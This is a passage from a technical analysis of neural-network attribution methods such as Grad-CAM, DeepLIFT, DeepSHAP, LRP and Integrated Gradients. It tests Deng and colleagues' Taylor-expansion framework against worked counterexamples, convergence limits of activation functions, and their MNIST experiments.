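Each product c_k·A_k(p) looks like Gradient×Input with an averaged gradient, and Deng and colleagues prove, under three simplifications, that it is a first-order term.

It covers the scores before the final ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. If two locations score 3 and −2 before the ReLU, the sum is 1. After it, the scores are 3 and 0, and the sum is 3. The published heatmap therefore lacks completeness even when the scores before the ReLU have it.

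The theorem also treats the activations as the input features, so the claim that Grad-CAM uses no interactions holds only at the layer whose activations it uses. An activation usually depends on many pixels, so its single-feature effect can include interactions between them. For example, if A = x₁·x₂ for two pixels and y = 3A, the effect of A involves only one activation but is entirely an interaction between the two pixels.

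The largest simplification is that the theorem applies to a linear model of the network, Σ_k c_k·Σ_p A_k(p) plus a remainder. Deng and colleagues cite the original Grad-CAM work as proof that the method explains the network as this linear model. In their 2021 version, they described it more cautiously as an approximate decomposition of the class score. There they write the class score as a function of the maps' average activations and show that a map's total score is a first-order term of that function, with a baseline of zero.

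The stand-in's accuracy depends on the layers above the feature maps. If the network averages each map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, as a standard ResNet does, the slope is the same at every location of a map and the stand-in is exact up to a constant. The scores before the ReLU are then complete relative to a baseline of zero activations. If the network applies a curved function to the averages, the slopes within a map are still equal, and Grad-CAM amounts to Gradient×Input on the activations, including its repeated counting.

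Other networks, such as VGG16, treat the locations differently, so averaging the slopes can mislead. Suppose a single map has two locations, and the class score is y = 4·A(1), which ignores the second location. The slopes are 4 and 0, so the map's weight is 2. With activations of 1 and 3, Grad-CAM gives the locations scores of 2 and 6. The irrelevant location gets the higher score, and the total is 8 although the class score is 4. Gradient×Input on the same activations gives the correct 4 and 0. Deng and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM in their numerical test, so they did not measure how far the stand-in departs from a trained network.

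## Methods that pass scores back layer by layer

Computing a function's Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 scores requires only running it on chosen inputs and taking its gradients. DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, DeepSHAP, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor also depend on how a network computes the function, because they start with a score at the output and pass it back through every unit. The running example is only a formula, so these methods can't score it until someone builds it as a network. Rescale then gives either 6, 4 and 2 (the Shapley values) or 7, 3 and 2 (the Integrated Gradients scores), depending on how the network is built.

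### Passing a score through one unit

Write the output of a unit with weights w_i, bias s and activation function σ as

y = σ(z₁ + … + z_n + s), where z_i = w_i·x_i

Like LRP-ε, the five rules work down through the layers, and they differ in how they divide a unit's score a_y among its inputs.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its "reference activation", its value when the network processes the baseline. These differences can carry a score through a unit whose gradient is zero, and they do not jump where the gradient jumps. DeepLIFT computes the scores in a single backward pass after the prediction. Below, Δz_i and Δy are the changes in z_i and y from the baseline to the input.

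One small unit is enough to compare the five rules. Let σ(u) = u³, with no bias, a baseline of zero and z = (2, 1, −1). The sum is 2, so y = 8, and the unit's own score is also 8. Real networks rarely use a cubic activation, but its Taylor series is finite, so all the effects fit in a table:

| Inputs involved | Taylor terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁³ | 8 |
| 2 | z₂³ | 1 |
| 3 | z₃³ | −1 |
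| 1 and 2 | 3z₁²z₂ + 3z₁z₂² = 12 + 6 | 18 |
| 1 and 3 | 3z₁²z₃ + 3z₁z₃² = −12 + 6 | −6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3z₂²z₃ + 3z₂z₃² = −3 + 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6z₁z₂z₃ | −12 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

The rules divide the 8 as follows. LRP-αβ has two settings, here α = 2 and β = 1.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 12 | 6 | −10 |
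| DeepSHAP | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| LRP-αβ | 32/3 | 16/3 | −8 |
| Deep Taylor | 16/3 | 8/3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 8, yet the score of input 3 ranges from −10 to 0.

### DeepLIFT Rescale

Rescale divides the unit's score in proportion to the changes in the z_i. Writing Δu for their sum, input i receives

(Δz_i/Δu) · a_y

In the cubic unit the shares are 2/2, 1/2 and −1/2, which gives 8, 4 and −4.

On a single unit, these are exactly the Integrated Gradients scores. Deng and colleagues prove it by following the straight line from baseline to input. If ũ is the unit's sum at the baseline, including the bias, then the sum at a fraction α of the way is ũ + α·Δu. The slope of y with respect to x_i at that point is w_i·σ′(ũ + α·Δu). Integrated Gradients averages this slope and multiplies it by the change in x_i. Since w_i times the change in x_i is Δz_i, the score is

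Δz_i · ∫₀¹ σ′(ũ + α·Δu) dα = Δz_i · [σ(ũ + Δu) − σ(ũ)]/Δu = (Δz_i/Δu) · Δy

Rescale passes on the same amount when the unit's score is Δy, so it has the same allocation weights by degree as Integrated Gradients. Input 1 of the cubic unit receives its own effect of 8, 8 + 2 from the two terms it shares with input 2, −8 + 2 from the two it shares with input 3, and −4 as its third of the −12 term shared by all three inputs, for a total of 8.

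The proof divides by Δu, so it doesn't cover units whose input changes cancel. For a cubic unit with a bias of 1 and z = (2, −2), Rescale's shares are 2/0 and −2/0, which are undefined. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 6 and −6, because the slope is 3 all along the line. A program can avoid the division by using the slope whenever Δu is close to zero.

In their 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues described the same rule with different weights. Each input receives its own first-order term plus a share Δz_i/Δu of all the higher-order terms, including terms that do not involve it. Measured from the baseline, the cubic unit has no first-order terms, so input 2 would receive half of everything, including half of input 1's own effect. The paper criticised Rescale for not distinguishing the higher-order contributions of different features. The later versions drop this criticism, because under the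 weights by degree no input receives any part of an effect that does not involve it.

Both descriptions give the right scores for every unit of this type. All the terms of total degree k together form a multiple of (Δu)^k, and input i's shares by degree add up to Δz_i/Δu of that total. We therefore cannot tell from Rescale's scores which description is correct. The 2020 criticism and the later approval both concern how the method is written down.

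### RevealCancel and DeepSHAP

Rescale uses only the net change in a unit's output. If a unit's positive and negative inputs cancel, Rescale may pass nothing back, even though both mattered. This happens in the network x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which outputs the smaller of two features. At (1,3) with a baseline of zero, the ReLU unit receives 1 and −3 and outputs 0, as it does at the baseline. Rescale passes nothing through it, so feature 1 gets the whole output of 1 through its direct connection and feature 2 gets 0.

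RevealCancel separates the inputs with positive Δz_i from the rest. Let Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ be the totals of the two groups. The positive group's part of the output change is

Δy⁺ = ½[σ(ũ + Δz⁺) − σ(ũ)] + ½[σ(ũ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − σ(ũ + Δz⁻)]

and swapping the plus and minus signs gives Δy⁻. As Deng and colleagues pointed out in 2021, these are the Shapley values of a game with two players, one for each group. The method then divides each group's part among the members in proportion to their Δz_i.

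In the cubic unit, the positive group contributes 3 to the sum. If it is added first, the output rises by 27, from 0 to 27. If it is added second, the output rises by 9, from −1 to 8. The average rise is 18, which is split 2:1 between inputs 1 and 2, so they score 12 and 6. Input 3 lowers the output by 1 if it is added first and by 19 if it is added second, so its average score is −10.

For the ReLU unit in the example with the smaller of two features, the positive input raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 otherwise, so Δy⁺ = ½ and Δy⁻ = −½. The unit's output enters the result with a minus sign. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 − ½ = ½ and feature 2 scores ½, which are the Shapley values. (The formula in the papers divides by Δy, which is zero here. Multiplying Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ directly by the outgoing weight of −1 avoids the division.)

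Substituting the Taylor terms into the formula for Δy⁺ gives the allocation weights. A term that involves only positive inputs appears in both brackets, so all of it goes to the positive group. A term that mixes positive and negative inputs appears only in the second bracket, so half of it goes to the positive group and half to the negative group. Within a group, each term's share is split among the inputs by degree, for the same reason as under Rescale. For example, the term 6z₁z₂z₃ = −12 gives −6 to input 3 and −3 each to inputs 1 and 2, whereas an equal split would give each input −4.

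The theorem in the 2021 version is reliable, but the worked example that follows it contains an error. The example gives feature 3 half of x₁x₂² and half of x₁³x₂, although neither term contains x₃.

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, treats every input of a unit as a separate player and passes the score back in proportion to the inputs' Shapley values. This divides each effect equally among the inputs involved. Input 1 of the cubic unit receives 8 + 9 − 3 − 4 = 10, input 2 receives 1 + 9 + 0 − 4 = 6, and input 3 receives −1 − 3 + 0 − 4 = −8. RevealCancel and DeepSHAP give the same scores for a unit with one positive and one negative input, because each of RevealCancel's groups then has a single member. If all the inputs are positive, RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale.

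The equal split holds only for exact Shapley values, which take a lot of computation for a unit with many inputs. In 2021, Deng and colleagues described DeepSHAP as an approximation to the Shapley value at each layer, averaged over many baselines. The 2023 theorem states an exact equality for a single baseline, so it describes an idealised version of the method.

### LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor

LRP-αβ also separates positive from negative inputs, but it goes by the sign of z_i itself, since LRP does not use differences from a baseline. It passes on

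- α · z_i/(sum of the positive z) · a_y to a positive input;
- −β · z_i/(sum of the negative z) · a_y to a negative input.

In the 2021 version's convention, the settings must satisfy α − β = 1, so that the scores a unit passes back add up to its own score. In 2023, Deng and colleagues wrote β with a plus sign and stated no condition. Putting α = 2 and β = 1 into the 2023 formula gives input 3 a score of 8 instead of −8, and a total of 24 instead of 8. The correct setting in that notation is β = −1.

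Even with the right signs, the amounts passed back add up to the unit's score only if the unit has both positive and negative inputs. When every input is positive, the formula with α = 2 passes back twice the unit's score.

Deep Taylor is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, so it divides the whole score among only the positive inputs. The name comes from an earlier derivation based on first-order Taylor expansions at a nearby "root point", where the function being expanded is zero. Deng and colleagues mentioned that derivation in 2020 but did not yet include either method among those they rewrote.

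In the cubic unit, inputs 1 and 2 alone would produce an output of 27. Input 3 lowers it to 8 but scores 0, so the positive inputs carry the whole reduction of 19. The effects divide like this:

| Effect of | Value | To input 1 | To input 2 | To input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
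| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −12 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **16/3** | **8/3** | **0** |

If a term contains any positive inputs, they divide it among themselves by degree. If it contains only negative inputs, the unit's positive inputs divide it in proportion to their z_i. In the third row, the negative input's own effect of −1 therefore goes to two inputs that had no part in it. When Deng and colleagues discuss the theorem, they mention only interactions between negative inputs as being assigned to the wrong inputs. This unit has only one negative input, so it has no such interactions. Their proof does cover that input's own effect, because it collects every term that involves only negative inputs.

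LRP-αβ gives positive inputs α times their Deep Taylor scores. For negative inputs, it applies the same rule with the roles of positive and negative inputs swapped, then multiplies the result by −β. With β = 1, input 3 gets −1 times the sum of all the effects in the table, or −8. That sum includes the 27 that inputs 1 and 2 produce without input 3. The shares of each effect add up to α − β = 1, but some inputs receive more than the whole effect and others receive a negative share.

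The proofs for both methods also change what the unit passes on. They divide y − ỹ, where ỹ = σ(s) is the unit's output when all the z_i are zero, whereas LRP itself starts from the output y. For a ReLU unit with a bias of 1 and z = (2, 1), y = 4 and ỹ = 1. Deep Taylor gives the inputs 8/3 and 4/3, but the formula in the proof gives them 2 and 1. The totals differ by 1, which is the output at the baseline, f(b). The shared form leaves this out because it contains only effects measured from f(b). To match the actual method, it needs an extra term that divides f(b) among the inputs. The method and the formula agree for a ReLU unit with a zero or negative bias, because ỹ is then zero.

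### From one unit to a network

The theorems for these five methods cover only one layer, with a single unit as the output and the layer below as the input features. Deng and colleagues state this restriction in the theorems, but it is easy to miss in their summary table, which lists the five formulas next to those for the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, where the output is the whole network's.

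The equality of Rescale and Integrated Gradients already fails with two layers. Consider

f = (x₁² + x₂)²

In the first layer, one unit computes h = x₁² and another passes x₂ on unchanged. The second layer computes y = (h + x₂)². At (1,2) with a baseline of zero, h is 1 and y is 9. Rescale divides the 9 in the ratio 1:2, so h receives 3 and x₂ receives 6. The unit h has only one input, so its 3 goes to x₁, and the final scores are (3, 6).

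Integrated Gradients works on the whole function, x₁⁴ + 2x₁²x₂ + x₂², whose terms have the values 1, 4 and 4. It splits the interaction term between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2:1, so the score is 1 + 8/3 = 11/3 for x₁ and 4 + 4/3 = 16/3 for x₂.

Both methods divide the same interaction of 4. In the top unit, this interaction appears as 2·h·x₂, with h and x₂ each to the first power, so Rescale splits it equally. The rule for the top unit does not account for the square, which is inside h. Halfway along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is ½ but h is only ¼. Applying the one-unit result to the top unit means assuming that h is halfway too.

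RevealCancel, DeepSHAP and Deep Taylor also give (3, 6) here. DeepSHAP's scores match the exact Shapley values in this case because h depends on only one feature. DeepSHAP also goes wrong when a hidden unit depends on more than one feature. For f = ((x₁ + x₂)² + x₃)² at (1,1,1), the hidden unit h = (x₁ + x₂)² is 4 and the output is 25. DeepSHAP gives h a score of 16 + 4 = 20 and x₃ a score of 1 + 4 = 5, then divides the 20 equally between x₁ and x₂ to get (10, 10, 5). The exact Shapley values are 31/3, 31/3 and 13/3, or about 10.3, 10.3 and 4.3. The scores differ because DeepSHAP uses h only with both features present or both absent, and leaves out the cases where just one is present and h is 1.

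The number of layers is a poor guide to how closely Rescale matches Integrated Gradients, although in 2021 Deng and colleagues called Rescale a "layerwise Integrated Gradients" and expected similar results in networks with few layers. If x₁⁹ replaces x₁² in the two-layer example and the input is (1,1), Rescale gives (2, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (2.8, 1.2). In a ReLU network without biases, however, the two methods agree at any depth if the baseline is zero. Every unit's baseline output is then zero, so Rescale, like LRP-ε, reduces to Gradient×Input, which equals Integrated Gradients in such networks.

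The one-unit results also hold for a network that has a single layer of nonlinear units and outputs a weighted sum of them. In such a network, Rescale equals Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP with exact values equals the Shapley value. This is because Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both linear, so the scores for the weighted sum are the weighted sums of the scores for the units.

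The experiments do not show whether the formulas hold for whole networks. Deng and colleagues left the backward methods out of the 2023 numerical test because the formulas mainly explain how scores pass from one layer to the next. In 2020 they had tested Rescale by comparing the formula with the method at each layer separately and averaging the errors. The average error was zero for a quadratic polynomial, 2.35% for a small network with sigmoid units and 32.76% for a convolutional network. They attribute the large errors on the convolutional network to the test's second-order Taylor approximation, which missed 42% of the output change on average. Even zero error at every layer would not rule out a gap across the whole network like the one between (3, 6) and (11/3, 16/3).

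### Different networks for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a more basic objection in 2017. They require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Their counterexample is a pair of small networks:

- F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different places, but F and G are the same function. The sums inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output zero.

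Between the zero baseline and the input (3,1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In F, the inputs of the top unit change by 3 and −1, a net change of 2, so Rescale gives scores of 3/2 and −1/2. In G, they change by 2 and −1, a net change of 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 3/2 and −1/2 for both networks.

Feature 1 alone raises the output to 2, feature 2 alone has no effect, and their interaction is −1. Rescale divides the interaction equally between the two features for F but assigns all of it to feature 2 for G.

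Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to Rescale's use of ratios of differences, which they write do not obey the chain rule. Gradients do obey it, so calculating them layer by layer gives the same result as differentiating the function directly. However, their formula covers a chain in which each quantity depends on only one other, and there the ratios do multiply correctly because the middle difference cancels. The problem arises when several inputs of a unit change at once. Rescale then uses the same ratio Δy/Δu for all of them, and that ratio depends on how the network groups its calculations.

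They make the same criticism of LRP, but whether it holds depends on the version. LRP-ε as Deng and colleagues define it equals Gradient×Input on ReLU networks when ε is negligible, so it gives (3, −1) for both F and G. A version that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives the same two sets of scores as Rescale.

RevealCancel, DeepSHAP and Deep Taylor each give F and G the same scores, but each gives different scores to some other pair of networks that compute the same function. For Deep Taylor, one such pair consists of a network that connects x₁ directly to the output and a network that computes it as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, with units that only add and subtract. At (1,1), the direct network gives the features scores of 1 and 0. In the other network, the top unit receives 2 and −1. Deep Taylor assigns the whole output of 1 to the positive input, then divides it equally between the features,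 so feature 2 scores ½ even though the function does not depend on it.

The running example can be built in two ways as well. The terms 3x₁, x₂² and 2x₃ need one unit each, which leaves 6x₁²x₂. A network with one nonlinear layer can compute this term from cubes of weighted sums:

6x₁²x₂ = 4(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ + 2x₂)³ − 3x₁³ + 4x₂³

A network with two nonlinear layers can first compute h = x₁² and then use squares:

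6x₁²x₂ = 3(h + x₂)² − 3h² − 3x₂²

At (1,1,1), Rescale splits the cubed terms, 32 and −27, into (16, 16) and (−9, −18). Feature 1 also gets −3 and feature 2 gets 4, so their totals are 16 − 9 − 3 = 4 and 16 − 18 + 4 = 2. In the other network, Rescale splits 3(h + x₂)² = 12 into 6 and 6, and subtracting 3 from each gives 3 and 3.

| Network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Same scores as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
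| Cubes, one nonlinear layer | 7 | 3 | 2 | Integrated Gradients |
| Squares, two nonlinear layers | 6 | 4 | 2 | Shapley value |

RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale on both networks, because none of the cubic or quadratic units receives a negative input.

This limits what we can learn about these methods from the shared form. The single-feature effects, the interaction effects and the Taylor terms depend only on the function, the input and the baseline, so they are identical for the two networks. A rule that sets the allocation weights from these quantities alone must give both networks the same scores, but Rescale gives them different scores. We can still find weights that reproduce either row of the table, but we have to look inside the network to choose between them. For the backward methods, the weights describe how each unit divides the score it has received, whereas for the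 Shapley value and Integrated Gradients they describe the attribution of the whole function.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a network often has more parameters than its function requires, so training can reach different parameter values for the same function, depending on where it started. Differences in attribution would then reflect the starting point of training. This is a strong objection if the scores are meant to explain how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Someone who wants to trace the calculation inside one network may accept scores that depend on its layers, but has to recompute them after any change to those layers. Even merging two consecutive linear layers into one, which leaves the outputs unchanged, can change Deep Taylor's scores, as the roundabout calculation of x₁ shows.

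## When the Taylor form is exact

A polynomial satisfies the Taylor identities exactly for any input and baseline because its Taylor series has finitely many terms. Most neural networks have infinite series. In their proofs, Deng and colleagues set the network's output equal to such a series without stating when this is valid. For networks of sigmoid or softplus units, equality is guaranteed only if the input is close enough to the baseline. For ReLU networks, the identities hold only where the features don't interact.

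### What has to converge

The output change can be split into effects only if the Taylor series around the baseline b adds up to f(x). Those effects equal the Harsanyi dividends only if the series also gives the right output at every masked input. The degree-based weights for Integrated Gradients require the series to match f along the whole line from b to x.

Grouping the terms by feature also changes their order, and reordering an infinite sum can change its total. The total stays the same if the series converges absolutely, meaning that it still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value. If the series converges absolutely at x, it also does so at the masked inputs and along the line, since masking only removes terms and stopping partway along the line only shrinks them. For a network of sigmoid or softplus units, absolute convergence also ensures that the sum equals f.

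Truncating the series at some order K leaves a remainder that belongs to no feature. The shared form is then an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the size of the remainder.

### Why the sigmoid's series stops at π

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is smooth for every real number u. Its Taylor series around 0 begins ½ + u/4 − u³/48 + u⁵/480, and adding more terms helps at u = 2 but makes things worse at u = 4:

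| Highest power included | Sum at u = 2 | Sum at u = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 2.300 |
| 7 | 0.873 | −1.154 |
| 9 | 0.884 | 4.445 |
| **Sigmoid** | **0.881** | **0.982** |

The boundary is at u = π, about 3.14. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) explains such limits with a simpler function, 1/(x + a), where a is positive. Its Taylor series around 0 diverges at x = 2a, even though the function is smooth between 0 and 2a, because the function divides by zero at x = −a. A Taylor series converges up to the same distance in every direction, so a breakdown at distance a on one side also limits it to distance a on the other.

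The sigmoid breaks down at a complex number, so a graph of the function doesn't show it. Complex numbers have the form p + q·i, where i² = −1, and fill a plane in which the real numbers are one line. The sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−u), is never zero on that line, but it is zero at iπ, a distance of π from 0, because e^(−iπ) = −1. Softplus, log(1 + e^u), has the same limit because it takes the logarithm of zero at iπ.

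The same reasoning gives the radius of convergence, the distance up to which the series works, for other activation functions:

| Activation function | Nearest breakdown to 0 | Radius around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Square or cube | none | unlimited |
| GELU | none | unlimited |
| Sigmoid, softplus | iπ | 3.14 |
| tanh | iπ/2 | 1.57 |
| ReLU | 0 | no series |

Many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. However, those models usually also contain divisions, for instance in their attention layers, and these divisions reintroduce breakdown points.

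For the sigmoid, the radius of convergence grows as the expansion point moves away from zero, as *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) found numerically. The exact radius at a real point ũ is the distance from ũ to iπ, √(ũ² + π²), which is about 5.1 at ũ = 4.

A unit's pre-activation is the sum it receives before applying its activation function. A masked input's pre-activation can be outside the radius even when the full input's is inside it. For example, suppose a sigmoid unit adds two features with values 4 and −3, with a baseline of zero. The pre-activation is 1 with both features, which is well inside the radius, but 4 with feature 1 alone, which is outside it. The Taylor terms of feature 1 therefore behave like those in the right-hand column of the first table and don't add up to any number. Its single-feature effect still exists as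 the difference between two outputs, 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482.

For a single unit, absolute convergence requires the absolute changes in the weighted inputs to add up to less than the radius. An image can easily break this condition. If 50 white pixels of value 1 have weights of 0.05 and another 50 have weights of −0.05, the pre-activation doesn't change, but the absolute changes add up to 5. In a deeper network, each hidden unit adds its own breakdown points, and no comparably simple formula gives the radius.

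### A ReLU unit

A Taylor series can converge to the wrong value, as it does for the earlier neuron f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1). The neuron's Taylor series at the baseline (0,0) is zero everywhere, but its output at (1,1) is 2, and the dividends are 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 1 for the pair.

The Shapley value depends only on these dividends, and its scores are (3/2, 1/2). For Integrated Gradients, the pre-activation along the line is −1 + 3α, so the neuron switches on at α = ⅓. Over the remaining two thirds of the line, the slopes are 2 and 1, which gives the scores (4/3, 2/3). Feature 1 therefore receives ⅓ of the interaction effect and feature 2 receives ⅔.

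A term with x₁·x₂² would be divided in the same way, but f contains no such term. Moving the input to (2,1) shows that the match is accidental. The output is then 4, feature 1 alone contributes 3, and the interaction effect is still 1. Integrated Gradients gives (16/5, 4/5), so features 1 and 2 receive 1/5 and 4/5 of the interaction. The powers in a Taylor term don't change with the input, so no single degree vector can account for both splits. The split changed because the neuron switches on at a different point on the line.

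The problem affects every network made only of linear layers and ReLU units. Such a network is linear away from its kinks, so all its Taylor terms of second or higher order are zero there. If its interaction effects were defined through Taylor terms, they would always be zero too. Its actual interactions all come from the kinks, which a Taylor series at one point cannot represent.

When the Taylor form is not exact, the weights of the Shapley value and Occlusion-1 still hold because they apply to whole dividends. DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients also remain equal on a single unit. The weights assigned by degree no longer hold. A decomposition that covers ReLU networks has to start from the function's outputs, as the one in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*, does.

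### Softplus as a substitute

Ordinary softplus, which Deng and colleagues advise using in place of ReLU, is a rather loose imitation of it. Dividing log(1 + e^(βu)) by β sharpens the bend, and the larger β is, the closer the function comes to ReLU. But the breakdown point moves to iπ/β, so the radius shrinks at the same rate as the gap:

| β | Largest gap to ReLU | Radius around 0 |
|---|---|---|
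| 1 | 0.69 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0314 |

A nonzero baseline doesn't solve this. The radius is then √(ũ² + (π/β)²), which approaches the distance from ũ to zero as β grows. When the function closely approximates ReLU, the series therefore converges only up to about the point where the unit would switch on or off.

In the neuron above, the pre-activation rises by 3, from −1 to 2. The Taylor series converges over that distance only if β is below about 1.11. At β = 1.11, softplus differs from ReLU by up to 0.62, compared with a change of 2 in the neuron's output.

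The scores themselves don't have this problem. With β = 10, the dividends are 1.00, 0.07 and 0.93, already close to the ReLU neuron's 1, 0 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67. But the first-order Taylor terms at the baseline add up to only about 0.0001, and the full series diverges.

The advice is good for someone willing to train and explain a softplus network with β around 1, provided the baseline is close enough to the input. It helps little with ReLU networks, because the results it extends to them, those about dividends, already hold there. It doesn't extend the weights by degree, which would be most useful for ReLU networks.

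### The 2021 test

Deng and colleagues first checked their formulas on 3,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a second-order polynomial and two three-layer networks with sigmoid units, one of them convolutional. For each image they ran the attribution method, then recalculated the scores from the formula, using only the first- and second-order terms of the Taylor series around the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 308,000 second-order terms and 81 million third-order ones.

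The mismatch is the squared length of the difference between the two lists of scores, divided by the squared length of the method's own list and averaged over the images.

| Method | Polynomial | Small sigmoid network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| Occlusion, 2×2 patches | 0 | 0.35% | 21.22% |
| Occlusion, 4×4 patches | 0 | 2.00% | 35.93% |
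| DeepLIFT Rescale | 0 | 2.35% | 32.76% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 3.50% | 40.29% |

They also measured the truncation error, which is the fraction of the output change that the second-order series missed. It averaged 0 for the polynomial, 0.084 for the small network and 0.420 for the convolutional one.

Squaring makes the mismatches look smaller than they are. A mismatch of 40.29% means the difference vector is typically about 63% as long as the vector of scores. For Occlusion-1 on the convolutional network, the figure is 36%.

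Deng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the missing higher-order terms rather than the formulas, and the table supports this explanation. Covering one pixel moves the image slightly away from the expansion point, covering 16 pixels moves it further, and Integrated Gradients changes all the pixels together. The mismatch rises in that order in both networks. For Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network, the mismatch also correlated strongly with the truncation error across the images (0.72), though this leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

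The test doesn't show whether adding more terms would remove the mismatch. If the convolutional network's series converges at the baseline, adding third- and fourth-order terms should eventually reduce the 42% mismatch. If some units move beyond their radius of convergence, adding terms could increase it, as in the sigmoid's column for u = 4. Calculating the mismatch for baselines at several distances from the input would have helped distinguish these cases.

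### The 2023 test

In the later paper, Deng and colleagues moved the expansion point to the baseline, which they made by adding Gaussian noise to the input. They again used MNIST and second-order terms, but dropped the convolutional network and DeepLIFT and added three methods.

| Method | Polynomial | Small sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion, 2×2 patches | 0 | 2.36% |
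| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

They left out ReLU networks because jumps in these networks' gradients might cause a large measurement error. That understates the problem. A ReLU network doesn't have the higher-order terms that the formulas divide up, so measuring more precisely wouldn't help.

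The 3.50% and 0.82% figures for Integrated Gradients are on different scales, because only the earlier measure squares the lengths. On the 2023 scale, the earlier 3.50% could be as much as 19%, so the fall to 0.82% shouldn't be read as a fourfold improvement.

The baselines differ as well. When the distance from the expansion point halves, third-order terms shrink to an eighth and first-order terms to a half, so the relative error falls to about a quarter. Using the input plus a little noise as the baseline therefore favours a second-order formula. Deng and colleagues don't state the size of the noise in their description of the test. The low errors show that the formulas work near the input, but not that two orders are enough for a black baseline, which many users choose.

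Both tables also give 0.12% for Integrated Gradients on the polynomial, where the only error comes from approximating the integral. The same error should produce very different percentages under the two measures. The match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that Deng and colleagues reused the earlier number or that one of the printed formulas isn't the one they used.

With only first- and second-order terms, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients have the same formula. If the baselines were also the same, the test compared both methods with the same reconstructed scores. Both were close to those scores, so in that case the two methods must have agreed to within about 2% on this network.

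The leftover errors contain some indirect evidence about the third-order weights. Suppose third-order terms make up most of what the formulas omit. With hundreds of pixels, nearly all third-order terms that involve a given pixel contain it to the first power, multiplied either by two other pixels or by the square of one other.

- Occlusion-1 gives the pixel the whole term in both cases.
- Integrated Gradients gives it a third in both cases.
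- The Shapley value gives it a third in the first case and half in the second.

Compared with the error for Integrated Gradients, the error for Occlusion-1 should then be three times as large, and the error for the Shapley value roughly 1 to 1.5 times as large. The reported errors are 0.82% for Integrated Gradients, 2.46% for Occlusion-1 and 1.18% for the Shapley value, which give ratios of 3.0 and 1.4. The errors for Prediction Difference and Expected Gradients, which average Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients over baselines, also have a ratio of 3.0. These five errors fit the weights well, but they are limited evidence because they come from one small network.

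The tests support the algebra for small smooth models, most firmly up to second order. The 2021 test also shows that the first two orders are far from enough even for a three-layer convolutional network. No published test seems to have tried the formulas on anything larger. Deng and colleagues used VGG and ResNet image classifiers in other experiments, but those measured how well the methods located objects in photographs, not whether the formulas reproduce the methods' scores.

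## Decompositions that need no Taylor series

Several groups have explained attribution using only a model's outputs, so their accounts also cover the interactions in ReLU networks. The accounts differ in how they represent an absent feature and in which methods they cover.

### Synergy functions

The Harsanyi dividend gives one number for each subset of features at a particular input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same alternating sum of masked outputs but let the input vary, so each subset S gets a function of the input, which they call a synergy function.

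Each feature ranges over an interval, so the possible inputs form a box, and the baseline b is a fixed point in that box. In the running example, the synergy functions are 3x₁, x₂², 2x₃ and 6x₁²x₂. With non-negative features and a zero baseline, max(x₁, x₂) has no Taylor series at the baseline, but it still has synergy functions, which are x₁, x₂ and −min(x₁, x₂).

Unless it is zero everywhere, a synergy function depends on all the features in S and on no others. It is also zero whenever one of those features equals its baseline value. If feature i is at its baseline, adding i to a set T leaves the masked input x_T unchanged but flips the sign of the corresponding term in the sum, so the terms cancel in pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function with both properties a pure interaction of S.

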